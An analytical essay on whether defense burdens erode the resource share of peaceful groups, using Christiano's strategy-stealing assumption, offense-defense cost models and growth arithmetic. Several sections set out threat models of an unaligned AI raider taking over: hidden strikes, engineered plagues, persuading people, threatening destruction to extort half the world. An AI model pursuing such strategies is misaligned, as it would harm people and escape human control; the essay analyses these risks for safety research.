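# Defense spending and whether it erodes the share of resources held by peaceful groups

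## What the question is and how a defense burden can change shares

Defense spending is whatever a group gives up to stop others from taking or destroying what it has. States spend mostly on soldiers and weapons, while companies may spend on guards, locks and computer security. Money spent this way cannot go into factories or research, so a group that must defend itself usually grows more slowly than it would in a safer world. If this spending never ends and some groups avoid it, resources might eventually shift from those who build to those who attack.

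A group's share is the fraction of all resources, and so of influence over the future, that it holds. A peaceful group gains by producing and investing, and arms only to keep what it has. A raider gains by taking or destroying what others hold. A raider could be a state, a criminal gang or an AI system, and the AI case brought the question into AI safety research.

### Ninety-nine groups and one

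In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then direct at least 99% of the universe's resources. Christiano took the argument for this hope from the researcher Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and as effective at acquiring influence, then the AI and the 99 groups differ only in their goals. Each should therefore expect 1% of the final influence, which leaves the humans with 99%.

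Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* considers games in which each of n players picks an action and then receives a share. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The games are symmetric, meaning that if two players trade places and actions, they also trade shares and nothing else changes. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are.

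The large coalition can copy the small coalition's strategy. It splits into k − 1 teams, each the size of the small coalition, and any leftover players can do anything. Each team picks its actions at random in the same way as the small coalition, so by symmetry all k groups have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the small coalition's expected share is at most 1/k. Christiano's case is k = 100.

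Taylor's theorem can guarantee a majority less than its proportional share. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone on the more popular color pays one dollar into a pot that the others divide. Two allies who always split, one on each color, will beat the other three however those three play. If the payoffs are rescaled to add up to 1, the three get at most half, though they are 60% of the players, and half is also all that the theorem guarantees them. This rounding problem disappears for a group of 99%, but the proof offers little assurance to a bare majority. It offers none to a minority, since Taylor also constructed a game in which any majority can capture nearly everything.

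Christiano extends this idea to the real world as the strategy-stealing assumption: whatever strategy one group uses to gain influence, a group of similar size with other goals can match it. The name comes from the theory of board games, where a player can sometimes "steal" an opponent's winning strategy. To match a strategy, a group needs an equally good one, which doesn't have to copy the original move by move.

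Even so, the assumption is a strong one. Taylor pointed out that the large coalition must know something about its opponents' strategies before it can copy them, and that in practice the best way to gain resources depends on where a group is. The theorem also concerns fractions of resources rather than the total, which matters for defense. If all hundred groups raid one another, each may still expect a hundredth of what remains, but that may be very little.

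### Why cheap attacks strain the argument

Suppose the AI's best strategy is to attack. It has 99 human groups to target. A human group that tried to copy this strategy would have no clear target, because the other 98 human groups are its allies and the AI may be hard to find, own little worth attacking, or be far less fragile than the people it threatens. A peaceful group can threaten to retaliate, which helps if the threat is credible, but much of the time it will have to defend itself instead.

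*Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates that equipping one typical military installation with layered defenses against small drones would cost about $74 million, plus at least $5 million a year for support. Each site needs its own equipment, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of sites. Equipping a hundred sites would cost about $7.4 billion, plus at least $500 million a year for support.

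A group with 99 times the sites and 99 times the wealth of a one-site group spends the same fraction of its resources on defense, so the size of its bill alone does not threaten its share. The threat comes from a raider that has hardly any sites, or that sees little need to guard its sites because its neighbors are peaceful. The raider then avoids a cost that everyone else must pay, and the symmetry in Taylor's proof no longer holds.

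This problem could persist even after a technical solution to alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers aligned AI systems defending against hostile ones of similar power. It concludes that nobody yet knows which side would have the advantage, so an existential threat might remain.

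### Measuring the burden

The key quantity is the defense burden, the fraction of a group's resources that goes to security in a given period. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calculates each country's "military burden", its military spending as a share of GDP. The world figure was 2.5% in 2025 (SIPRI, 2026). This only roughly measures a state's defense burden, because it includes weapons for attack as well as defense and leaves out private security.

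Two sides of the same war can bear very different defense burdens. SIPRI estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its military in 2025, or 7.5% of its GDP, while Ukraine spent $84.1 billion, or 40% of its GDP, up from 3.7% in 2016. These figures imply that Russia's economy was about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, which is why Ukraine's burden was much heavier even though it spent less than half as much. In Christiano's case, by contrast, the raider is the smaller side.

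Adequate defense here means enough protection to keep expected losses from attack at a level the group accepts, even if some attacks get through. In October 2024, Iran fired two hundred ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, writes in the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that Israel let some of the less dangerous missiles through to save interceptors. He estimates that if 10% of the missiles had reached cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded in crowded streets, a loss Israel would not accept.

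Whether adequate defense is affordable depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender must spend to stop it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a standard illustration: if an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender with $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favors the defender. They object that this treats the balance as a constant, as if $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. The balance can therefore shift as both sides spend more, even if their technology stays the same.

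The cost-exchange ratio is a narrower measure, used for single attacks. It is the defender's cost of stopping one attack divided by the attacker's cost of making it, so a high ratio is bad for the defender. (Some writers on missile defense invert the fraction.) In a famous recent example, the US Navy fired a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, which gives a ratio of 1,000. But Wes Rumbaugh's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that American defensive missiles cost on average only about twice as much as American offensive ones. The ratio can therefore be 2 or 1,000, depending on which weapons are compared.

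Rumbaugh and Mitchell both object to the ratio on other grounds. They argue that a $2 million missile that saves a $2 billion ship is a good purchase, whatever the attacker paid. That is surely right as advice to the ship's captain, but an attacker who can force such purchases often enough can still ruin the buyer, even if each one is worth making. CSIS acknowledges in its analysis that the United States cannot afford to intercept Houthi missiles forever, and that air defense gives it time to end the threat by other means.

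Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, had this problem in mind in 1985, when the United States was exploring defenses against Soviet missiles. According to *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022), Nitze required any new system to be "cost effective at the margin". This test compares the cost of the next unit of defense with the cost of the next unit of attack. A defender who fails it can be outspent, even if the existing defenses are good.

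*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states choosing how much to arm and whether to attack, finds that arms burdens do not simply rise as attacking gets easier. Burdens are low when defenders have a large advantage, because little is needed to deter an attack. The two states fare worst when the attacker has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes heavy arming and any wars are large. When the attacker has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. This limits the harm to the states' welfare but does much less to protect the loser's share.

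### The arithmetic of shares

Call the peaceful group's resources P and the raider's R. Each side reinvests everything it does not spend on conflict, at the same return r. The peaceful group has a defense burden of d, so it grows at r(1 − d). The raider spends a fraction a on attacks and its own security combined, and grows at r(1 − a). Leaving aside loot and damage, the ratio P/R then changes at the rate

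r(1 − d) − r(1 − a) = r(a − d).

So shares depend on the difference between the two burdens, and a peaceful group's share shrinks only if its burden is heavier than the raider's. If the group spends 10% of its resources on security and the raider also spends 10%, their shares stay the same. If the raider instead spends half its resources on attacks, the peaceful group's share grows.

If resources return 5% a year, and the defense burden is 3% of that return for a peaceful group and 1% for a raider, the ratio of the peaceful group's resources to the raider's falls by 0.1% a year. Over a century, a ratio of 99:1 falls to about 89.6:1, and the peaceful group's share falls from 99% to about 98.9%.

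Suppose instead that one attack destroys 10% of the peaceful group's resources and the burdens are equal from then on. The ratio drops at once from 99:1 to 89.1:1, which is again a share of about 98.9%. After a hundred years the shares in the two cases are almost identical. But the attack causes a one-time loss, after which the ratio stays at 89.1:1. The gap in burdens in the first case causes a growth loss, which slows the group's growth every year, so the ratio keeps falling for as long as the gap lasts.

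The ratio falls further when more growth lies ahead. If resources would grow by a factor of G without any security spending, the gap divides the ratio by G^(d − a). Over a thousandfold expansion, a gap of two percentage points cuts the ratio by about 13%, which is barely noticeable when it starts at 99:1. A gap of forty points cuts it from 99:1 to about 6:1, or a share of 86%.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the defender's costs arise. Suppose the defender must spend c times what the raider spends on each attack, where c is the cost-exchange ratio, and the raider's whole burden goes into attacks. The raider then spends aR, the defender spends caR, and the peaceful burden is d = caR/P. This exceeds the raider's burden, a, only if c is greater than P/R. With resources split 99:1, a cost-exchange ratio of 2 is harmless, but at a ratio of 1,000, a raider that spent 5% of its resources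 on attacks would force the peaceful group to spend about half of its own. The threshold falls as the peaceful group's share falls. At 10:1, any cost-exchange ratio above 10 is enough, so once this kind of erosion starts, it speeds up.

If the defender must instead protect every site whether or not an attack comes, as with drone defenses at military bases, the raider's own spending hardly matters, and a believable threat may be enough to force this spending. When a is close to zero, the ratio falls at a rate of nearly rd.

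This simplified account leaves out consumption and theft. A group that pays for its guards by consuming less may not slow its growth at all. Theft matters more. Suppose a raider steals 0.1% of a peaceful group's resources each year. If the peaceful group starts out 99 times as large as the raider, the first year's theft adds 9.9% to the raider's resources, and the ratio of the peaceful group's resources to the raider's falls by roughly a tenth. If the raider had destroyed the same amount instead, the ratio would have fallen by only 0.1%. At a 5% return, raising the defense burden by five percentage points lowers the ratio by only 0.25% a year, so a rich peaceful group should be willing to spend that much to stop even small thefts.

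On one view, a peaceful group that starts with a large share of resources will keep nearly all of it, because adequate defense takes a limited fraction of those resources and raiders use up a lot of their own. On the other view, attackers can keep making the group lose more than they lose themselves, and the difference compounds until they hold a large part of what the group once had.

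## The view that defense is a bounded cost and shares survive it

People who expect shares to survive accept that peaceful groups have disadvantages. Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on. His reasons for expecting small losses mostly concern what people want and how many of them there are, so they don't depend on any particular weapon.

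### Patience, defense and the power of a majority

One worry is that humans have better uses for their money than competing for influence. Christiano imagines that an AI with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of them to long-term influence, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. He would not be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence. Humans would be putting in 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI 1%, so the AI's share of the total would be 1 in 10.9, or about 9%.

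Christiano regards this as a one-time loss. To see why, suppose humanity consists of savers, who care about the long run and own a tenth of human wealth, and spenders, who own the rest. The savers can reinvest as much of their returns as the AI does, so they keep pace with it from then on. But this works only if the savers' tenth is set aside. If humans as a whole instead reinvest a tenth of their returns each year while the AI reinvests everything, the result is a growth loss rather than a one-time loss. At a 5% return, human wealth grows by 0.5% a year and the AI's by 5%, so a 99:1 ratio of human to AI wealth falls to 1:1 in about a century. Christiano suggests that a majority might take back the AI's advantage by taxing savers, though it would have to notice the problem and agree on the tax while it was still a majority.

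Defense is an easier case than saving because impatient people want it too. Even someone who doesn't care about the year 3000 wants to avoid being robbed or killed this year. Christiano therefore expects short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defense and gathering resources, although he says he isn't confident of this.

The exceptions are defenses that make life worse for the people they protect. If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can subvert it by manipulating the owner. The owner could stay safe by talking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that everyone would accept this. He also thinks that putting humans into storage and reviving them later would protect them from an engineered plague, but that most people would hate it and it almost certainly won't be necessary. Security budgets don't include harms like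 these, and a group that refuses to accept them will be less safe than one would expect from its wealth.

Christiano's last reason is that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. A group with 99% of the world's resources can outlaw a weapon, inspect the places where someone might build it, and disarm anyone who does. I would put a lot of weight on this if the raider were a known rival in a known location. I would put much less weight on it if the raider were hidden and preparing a single decisive strike, since the majority would have to find the raider before it could use its size.

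### How efficient a small raider has to be

Even if the majority can't stop a small raider from attacking, the raider has trouble gaining from it. Suppose the raider owns 1% of the world's resources and spends a tenth of them on attacks, which is 0.1% of the world's resources. The majority owns the other 99%, so to spend the same fraction on defense it would have to spend 9.9% of the world's resources, 99 times as much as the raider. If it can hold off the attacks for less than that, it spends a smaller fraction of its resources than the raider does, and its share rises according to the growth formula r(a − d).

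The formula also shows what happens later. Let the cost-exchange ratio be c, so that the peaceful burden is d = caR/P. Substituting this into r(a − d) and multiplying by P/R gives the yearly change in P/R:

ra(P/R − c).

If the raider keeps spending the same fraction a, and resources would have grown by a factor of G without any security spending, a ratio that starts at 99:1 ends at

c + (99 − c)G^a.

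Suppose resources expand a thousandfold and the raider still spends a tenth of its own. If defense costs twice as much as attack, the ratio of the peaceful group's resources to the raider's rises from 99:1 to about 195:1, and the raider's share falls from 1% to 0.5%. If defense costs 150 times as much, the ratio falls to about 48:1, which still leaves the peaceful group with 98%. If it costs 200 times as much, defense consumes everything the peaceful group has by the time resources would otherwise have grown about 320-fold.

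So the loss is small or negative across a very wide range of cost-exchange ratios, but catastrophic above the threshold. Below the threshold, every dollar a raider spends on attacks lowers its own share, so it has no reason to attack if it wants a larger share, unless it can steal enough to cover its costs. Holders of this view can reasonably expect many would-be raiders to realize this and invest in something else.

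The 99% benefit from their 99-to-1 advantage in resources only if they defend themselves jointly. Suppose they are 99 separate groups, each as rich as the raider, and none can rely on the others for help. The raider can send its whole force against any one of them, so each must be able to stop that force alone. If the raider spends a tenth of its resources on the force, and stopping it costs as much as building it, each group must also spend a tenth. The advantage disappears, even though the cost-exchange ratio in each battle is only 1. A shared missile defense or a patch that protects every computer would restore much of it, but guards would not, because every gate needs its own.

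### The price of keeping one's goals in a race

A group might also fall behind because it wants to do something with its resources besides compete. In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, tried to estimate how large this disadvantage would be in a race to settle space. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, while the other wants only to expand as fast as possible.

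Both would send out self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes there and send those onward. A probe needs an AI system to run it, star charts for navigation and a large library of technical knowledge, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start creating happy lives later would add perhaps one part in a billion to the data. Data storage might be a tiny part of the probe's mass, most of which would be fuel, engines, shielding and factories. Shulman therefore guessed that the instruction might slow travel by one part in a trillion.

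A trillionth of a ten-billion-light-year journey is a hundredth of a light-year. At close to the speed of light, the probes with a purpose would arrive about four days late. Stars in our part of the galaxy are typically several light-years apart, so where the stars happen to be would matter far more than the delay.

The instruction can be so short because it postpones everything else. The peaceful civilization races as hard as its rival, even wasting resources where this gains speed, and begins to use what it holds only when there is little left to win. This takes patience, which Shulman pointed out is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Error-correcting codes can also keep the instruction intact over many generations of copying, far better than biological reproduction can.

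The argument depends on the race to claim stars eventually ending. It will end because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Shulman put the limit at a few billion light-years. If there were unclaimed stars in every direction forever, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive, because faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. Since growth must instead stop after a known amount, the total loss from growing more slowly is bounded, and it hardly matters if the rate of loss is small enough.

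All this concerns the cost of keeping one's goals while competing and leaves out the cost of fighting. A reader objected that each settled star might need so much defense that little would remain for anything else. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are large. He allowed that the need for defense might disrupt very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, but thought a civilization could at least use its resources quickly. That is a sensible fallback, though having to hurry because of enemies is already a loss.

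### Whether settled resources are cheap to hold

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems. The first is an arms race, in which each side builds weapons because the other does, though both would prefer smaller arsenals and lower spending. Since both gain by stopping, the remedy is an agreement that each side can trust, and Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced technology will make such agreements easier. The second, harder problem is a lasting competitive advantage, which one side may have because, for example, it is willing to lie, has no frail humans to protect, or wants expansion for its own sake. That side has no reason to give up its advantage, so the two may not be able to reach an agreement.

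An arms race that burdens both sides equally leaves their shares unchanged, which helps the bounded-cost view. Only a lasting advantage for the raider can keep eroding the peaceful group's share, and whether a raider can have one depends heavily on how much a group must spend to hold resources it has already settled.

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defense has the advantage in space warfare, but he doesn't share their confidence. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to the talk that defense dominance is perhaps 80% likely, and on that basis estimated that leaving purely expansionist rivals unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. He thinks defense is favored because whoever reaches a resource first can use a small fraction of it for defenses, and an attacker must then send far more across space to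 overcome them.

The 80% is a judgment rather than the result of a model. It leaves a one-in-five chance that the cost isn't bounded as this view requires, and an expected loss of 20% is very large compared with Christiano's one-time losses. Greenblatt himself thinks competition would need serious restraints if defense turned out to be weak, or while nobody knew whether it was.

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, works through the physics for two mature civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. The attacker has three main weapons:

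- **Lasers** could concentrate the power of a whole galaxy, about 10^35 watts, on a small region. That would blow the Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second, with no warning. But the attacker aims using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that changes course at random.
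- **Projectiles** at nine-tenths of the speed of light can steer toward a moving target. They also give up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender only has to blind them or push them slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching them.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down when they arrive. Their braking would be visible for thousands of years, and they would then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

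Millidge concludes that a prepared civilization could survive such a war with a relatively small fraction of its resources, and that the attacker would use more resources on conquest than it gained. For example, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would end up with fewer by invading a neighboring galaxy than by staying at home.

To prepare, however, the defender must give up efficient structures around stars and scatter its people and computers among billions of moving habitats, so messages between them take longer and large minds think more slowly. Because lasers give no warning, it must scatter before any war begins and stay scattered forever, even if the raider never fires. If the raider has to scatter too, shares needn't change, but a raider that trusts its neighbors not to shoot first can stay concentrated and grow faster. Greenblatt raised the related doubt that the most efficient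 large structures may be too slow to dodge, in which case real safety would take a lot of resources.

Millidge's argument depends mostly on distance, and the defender's advantage shrinks when the two sides share a galaxy or live in neighboring solar systems. Rob Wiblin, in *War in Space* (2026), applies this to humanity, which lives on one planet with a predictable orbit and has none of the defenses the argument assumes. He expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it. If he is right, defense that needs few resources will preserve the shares that exist when settlement ends, including any that a raider has gained by then, but it won't protect a peaceful group in the centuries before.

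### When conflict can destroy the total

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI risk, objects to the symmetry argument itself. The theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* assumes a fixed total to divide, but a destructive conflict reduces the total.

Competition can shrink the total without changing anyone's share. In one of Wei Dai's examples, two players each own half of a galaxy and burn part of it in a race for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each has burned. In equilibrium, each burns half of what it owns, and they split the second galaxy evenly. A quarter of all the resources is gone, but each player still has half of the rest. Greenblatt doubts that a real race would be so wasteful, because he thinks a civilization could send probes at almost the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources.

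Wei Dai's button game is more troubling. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. They differ only in that A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0.

A moves first and can surrender, press a button, or pass. If A surrenders, B wins. If A presses the button, A has a 60% chance of victory and there is a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with the 60% chance going to B. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

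If B gets a turn, it will press, because pressing is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 60% of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once, and B wins everything without pressing the button. A has the same button and moves first, but it can't profitably copy B's strategy because it has more to lose from a disaster.

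A defender of the bounded-cost view can answer that A is a poor model of a peaceful group facing a raider. A surrenders only because it values B's victory two-thirds as much as its own. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press instead, and a peaceful group would presumably value a raider's victory at much less than that. Even then, A would be accepting a 40% chance that everyone loses. A better answer is that the game makes the two sides equally strong. A group with 99% of the resources might be able to take the button away before play begins, which is Christiano's point about stopping a minority.

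Greenblatt answers that if people solved alignment almost completely, the total would be close to fixed for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources. He makes a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. He puts the chance that a civilization could trigger it at around 40%, but leaves it out of his 80% estimate for defense dominance because nobody gains resources by it. That is a fair way to define defense dominance, though the estimate therefore covers raiders who want to take resources and not those willing to destroy them.

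Christiano had already included a threat of this kind among the eleven failures he lists. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this threat. Christiano says he has no strong view of how serious the problem is but can imagine it being a big deal. If the majority gave in, its share would fall from 99% to 50% without an attack, however little it spent on defense.

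## The view that the cost compounds and favors those who attack

People who expect peaceful groups to lose ground think a raider can win through a small but permanent difference in defense burden, without threatening to destroy the world. Peaceful groups have things to guard that a raider may not own, and they must guard all of them constantly. If this makes their burden even slightly heavier than the raider's, the difference compounds over time.

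A group's share of resources can shrink even while the group gets richer. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined agents that make time for love, art and play competing with agents that do nothing except spread. The playful agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive forever in undiminished numbers while controlling an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom counted the second outcome as a disaster too, because their rivals would use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile. He offered it as a possibility rather than a forecast.

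### What people must guard and machines may not

Human fragility is one of the eleven exceptions on Christiano's list. People need air, food and health, so a raider that can't get into a group's factories can instead release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that feed the group. An AI that cares only about making paperclips needs no food and can't catch a disease.

The group can't solve this by leaving its wealth to machines and its people unprotected. Its AI systems pursue whatever those people want, and Christiano points out that this is a simple goal only while the people are alive to ask. If they die, the machines may survive without a clear goal for using the wealth. The paperclip-maker doesn't have this problem because its goal is in its code, which it can copy to many places.

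When both sides are fragile, fear of their own weapons restrains them. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imaginary country that has never used its contagious germs because the disease might spread back to its own people. When a neighbor builds impenetrable walls against invasion, the country can use the germs because the walls would also contain the disease. A machine raider could use them even without the walls, since it can't get sick.

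Machines, however, also depend on complicated infrastructure, which Christiano notes may be a greater or lesser liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. An AI that still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories can't kill them without harming itself, so the fragility argument gets stronger only as machines take over that work.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised another objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a well-known scenario of AI takeover. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also imagined tiny filters inside the body and an automatic process that tunes people's immune systems against each new germ as soon as someone discovers it.

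This works only if the defenders have an AI nearly as good as the attacker's and let it act as quickly. If they do, the remaining disadvantage may be small. Suppose the upkeep of all these filters adds one percentage point to the group's defense burden and nothing to the raider's. Over a thousandfold expansion, the ratio of the group's resources to the raider's would fall only from 99:1 to about 92:1.

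Filters don't help against persuasion, because people will keep talking to each other and an attacker can talk to them too. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano's example is "maximize the complexity of the universe", which might win converts faster than a more complex and subtle set of values. A group with subtle values can't copy such a campaign, because it works only for simple values.

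Conversion also moves shares faster than destruction does, because each convert brings resources to the other side. If 1% of the peaceful group's members, with average wealth, joined the raider, the ratio of the two sides' resources would drop from 99:1 to about 49:1.

Peaceful groups also care about things other than long-run influence, such as how they win. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a hostile AI can break laws that a defensive AI has to obey. Christiano adds that groups indifferent to the world's survival can use risky strategies that cautious groups must refuse.

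In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would often fail to stop bad AI of the same kind, partly because people wouldn't trust the good AI enough. If a defensive AI must ask permission before each countermeasure, it may act too late, but letting it act without permission is dangerous in itself. Byrnes doubts that better computer security or international coordination will be enough. The alternatives he considers include a massive defense system, forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI, and friendly AI that humans can't correct. Each would place a large burden on a peaceful group, though only part of that burden would appear in its security budget.

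### One gap is enough

An attacker can usually choose where to strike, so every site that needs its own guards must be able to stop the attacker's whole force, just as each of the 99 separate groups had to. The problem is worse if losing one site means losing everything. If an attacker strikes all of a group's hundred sites, and each has a 99% chance of surviving, the chance that they all survive is only 37%. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defense has the advantage at each one. In equilibrium, defenders sometimes surrender without spending anything.

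The attacker gains from being unpredictable, since a defender who knew the target could guard only that one. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2018) studied an attacker who needs to break only one of several networks. In every equilibrium of their model, the attacker strikes a single network, chosen at random.

In the experiments in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, the people playing attackers hit at most one target, which they picked arbitrarily, even under rules for which theory recommends attacking every target at once. As the prize became more valuable to the attackers, they spent more and won more often, while the defenders spent less. These defenders lost by cutting back, rather than by spending more and more until it ruined them, so a group's share of resources could fall even while its defense burden was falling.

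The strength of the argument that defenders must protect every point depends on how much damage one breach does. A group that loses one of a hundred separate warehouses may be able to accept losing 1% of its goods. It may not be able to accept the damage from a stolen password that opens every computer, or a plague that spreads from one city to all the others. A group can therefore protect itself by reducing the number of points or inputs through which someone can attack it, known as its attack surface, or by dividing its property so that damage doesn't spread.

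A defender can also give up some territory. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes a hypothetical invader who must spend three times as much as the defender to take half of a mountainous country, but only as much as the defender to take all of it, because the small population can't cover the whole territory. That defender can hold half the country for much less than it would take to hold all of it.

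A single successful attack could cause a total loss rather than a partial one. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that a hostile AI could defeat the whole defense by winning in any one domain that was enough for a takeover. One reader of Christiano's post claimed that current technology already favors attackers so strongly that a rogue AI with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory. The majority would have 399 times as much, but this wouldn't help it against an attacker it hadn't found.

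Another reader replied that Christiano had already covered this case, since human fragility and recklessness are both on his list. That is true, but listing an exception doesn't show how large it is. The 0.25% figure doesn't come from a model either. But if it is anywhere near right, the peaceful group could lose nearly everything at once, and slow differences in growth would hardly matter.

### Rivals that want only to expand

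Carlsmith uses the term "locust-like" for values that prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A paperclip-maker wants resources to make paperclips, so waste leaves it with fewer paperclips. An agent with locust-like values doesn't mind waste, and might burn a whole new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

Over a billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, a 1% advantage in speed becomes a lead of about ten million years. By comparison, Shulman's happy civilization arrived only four days late after a journey ten times as long. But burning more resources may not produce a 1% advantage, because a probe already traveling at 99.5% of the speed of light can't go 1% faster. So locusts gain a lot from waste only if ordinary probes travel well below the speed of light.

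Other savings don't depend on the physics of travel. Carlsmith suggests that locusts might enjoy building weapons, so an arms race would be partly a pleasure for them, while for a peaceful group it would be pure waste. A group that doesn't care what its successors want can also save the resources that others spend on keeping their goals fixed.

Carlsmith admits that he deliberately chose the values that would be hardest to bargain with, and real competition may never produce them. But a rival can benefit without being a complete locust. If starting to value power for its own sake gives a group a slight advantage, competition will favor groups that go further in the same direction.

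Greenblatt, in his reply to Carlsmith's talk, raised the threat of vacuum decay again. If vacuum decay is possible, a group with very few resources might be able to destroy everything unless someone prevents it everywhere. A peaceful civilization would then have to police regions it had no other use for. Greenblatt thought that, without serious precautions, vacuum decay could destroy about as much value as locusts could. Even if no one triggers it, the threat could also shift shares of resources, because a raider that wants to survive benefits from the policing whether or not it contributes, and so can leave all of it to the peaceful majority.

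### How a small difference grows

Suppose a peaceful group starts with 99% of all resources and a raider with 1%, and both earn a return of 5% a year. The peaceful group spends 10% of its return on defense and the raider spends nothing, so the peaceful group grows half a percentage point more slowly each year. Its share falls to about 98.4% after 100 years and 89% after 500, and the two sides have equal shares after about 920 years.

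If the return is 100% a year, which probably only a highly automated economy could reach, the gap is ten percentage points and parity takes only about 46 years.

Faster growth lets the raider catch up sooner but doesn't reduce the amount of growth it takes. In both cases, resources would have to expand about 10^20-fold, before subtracting security spending, for the raider to catch up. In energy terms, humanity would go from using about 20 trillion watts today to using the output of about five million suns. A 10% burden therefore doesn't threaten the majority until its civilization has spread to millions of stars. A 50% burden is much more dangerous, since the raider would catch up after only a ten-thousandfold expansion.

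Assuming that the raider spends nothing on conflict favors it as much as possible. Such a raider isn't attacking anyone, so fear alone must be making the peaceful group spend its 10%. If the raider has to spend 5% to maintain that fear, the spending gap halves and parity takes twice as long to reach. If it has to spend 10%, the peaceful group stops losing share.

The raider in this example also earns the same return as everyone else, so it must own something productive, and the more it owns, the more it has to guard. If its burden reaches 10% by the time it holds a tenth of the world's resources, the peaceful group stops losing share at that point and keeps the other nine-tenths.

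A raider that lives by theft has less to guard, but it needs other people to keep producing. Theft can make a small raider grow quickly, but it helps less as the raider catches up with its victims. Stealing 0.1% of the victims' resources each year adds almost 10% to the raider's own when the victims hold 99 times as much, but only 0.1% when both sides hold the same amount.

If there are several raiders, they also have to guard against each other. Carlsmith remarks that locusts would still have wars. Bostrom expected shifting alliances and saw no reason why everyone who values more than growth would be on the same side. He thought some of the playful agents might make good deals with the winners. If advanced agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those on the winning side might be safe forever. He still expected robbery to favor the single-minded agents on balance, because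 they would be more productive. A raider that consists of many copies of one AI with one goal might avoid infighting.

A drain that continues until the raider holds a large part of the world therefore needs several things to be true together:

1. The peaceful group's burden is heavier than everything the raider spends on attacks, its own security and other raiders, or theft makes up the difference.
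2. The extra burden slows the group's growth instead of coming out of its consumption.
3. The majority can't disarm the raider, make a deal with it or find a cheap defense that protects everyone.
4. The raider keeps its advantage as it grows and has more to guard.
5. Enough growth lies ahead for the difference to add up.

A raider can be rich or hidden, but it is hard to be both. A small raider can hide and has little to protect, but by the time it owns a tenth of the world's factories, its neighbors know where many of those factories are and can threaten them in return. The raider most likely to escape this problem, and the one that most worries AI safety researchers, is a widely scattered population of machines that share a goal and need no people.

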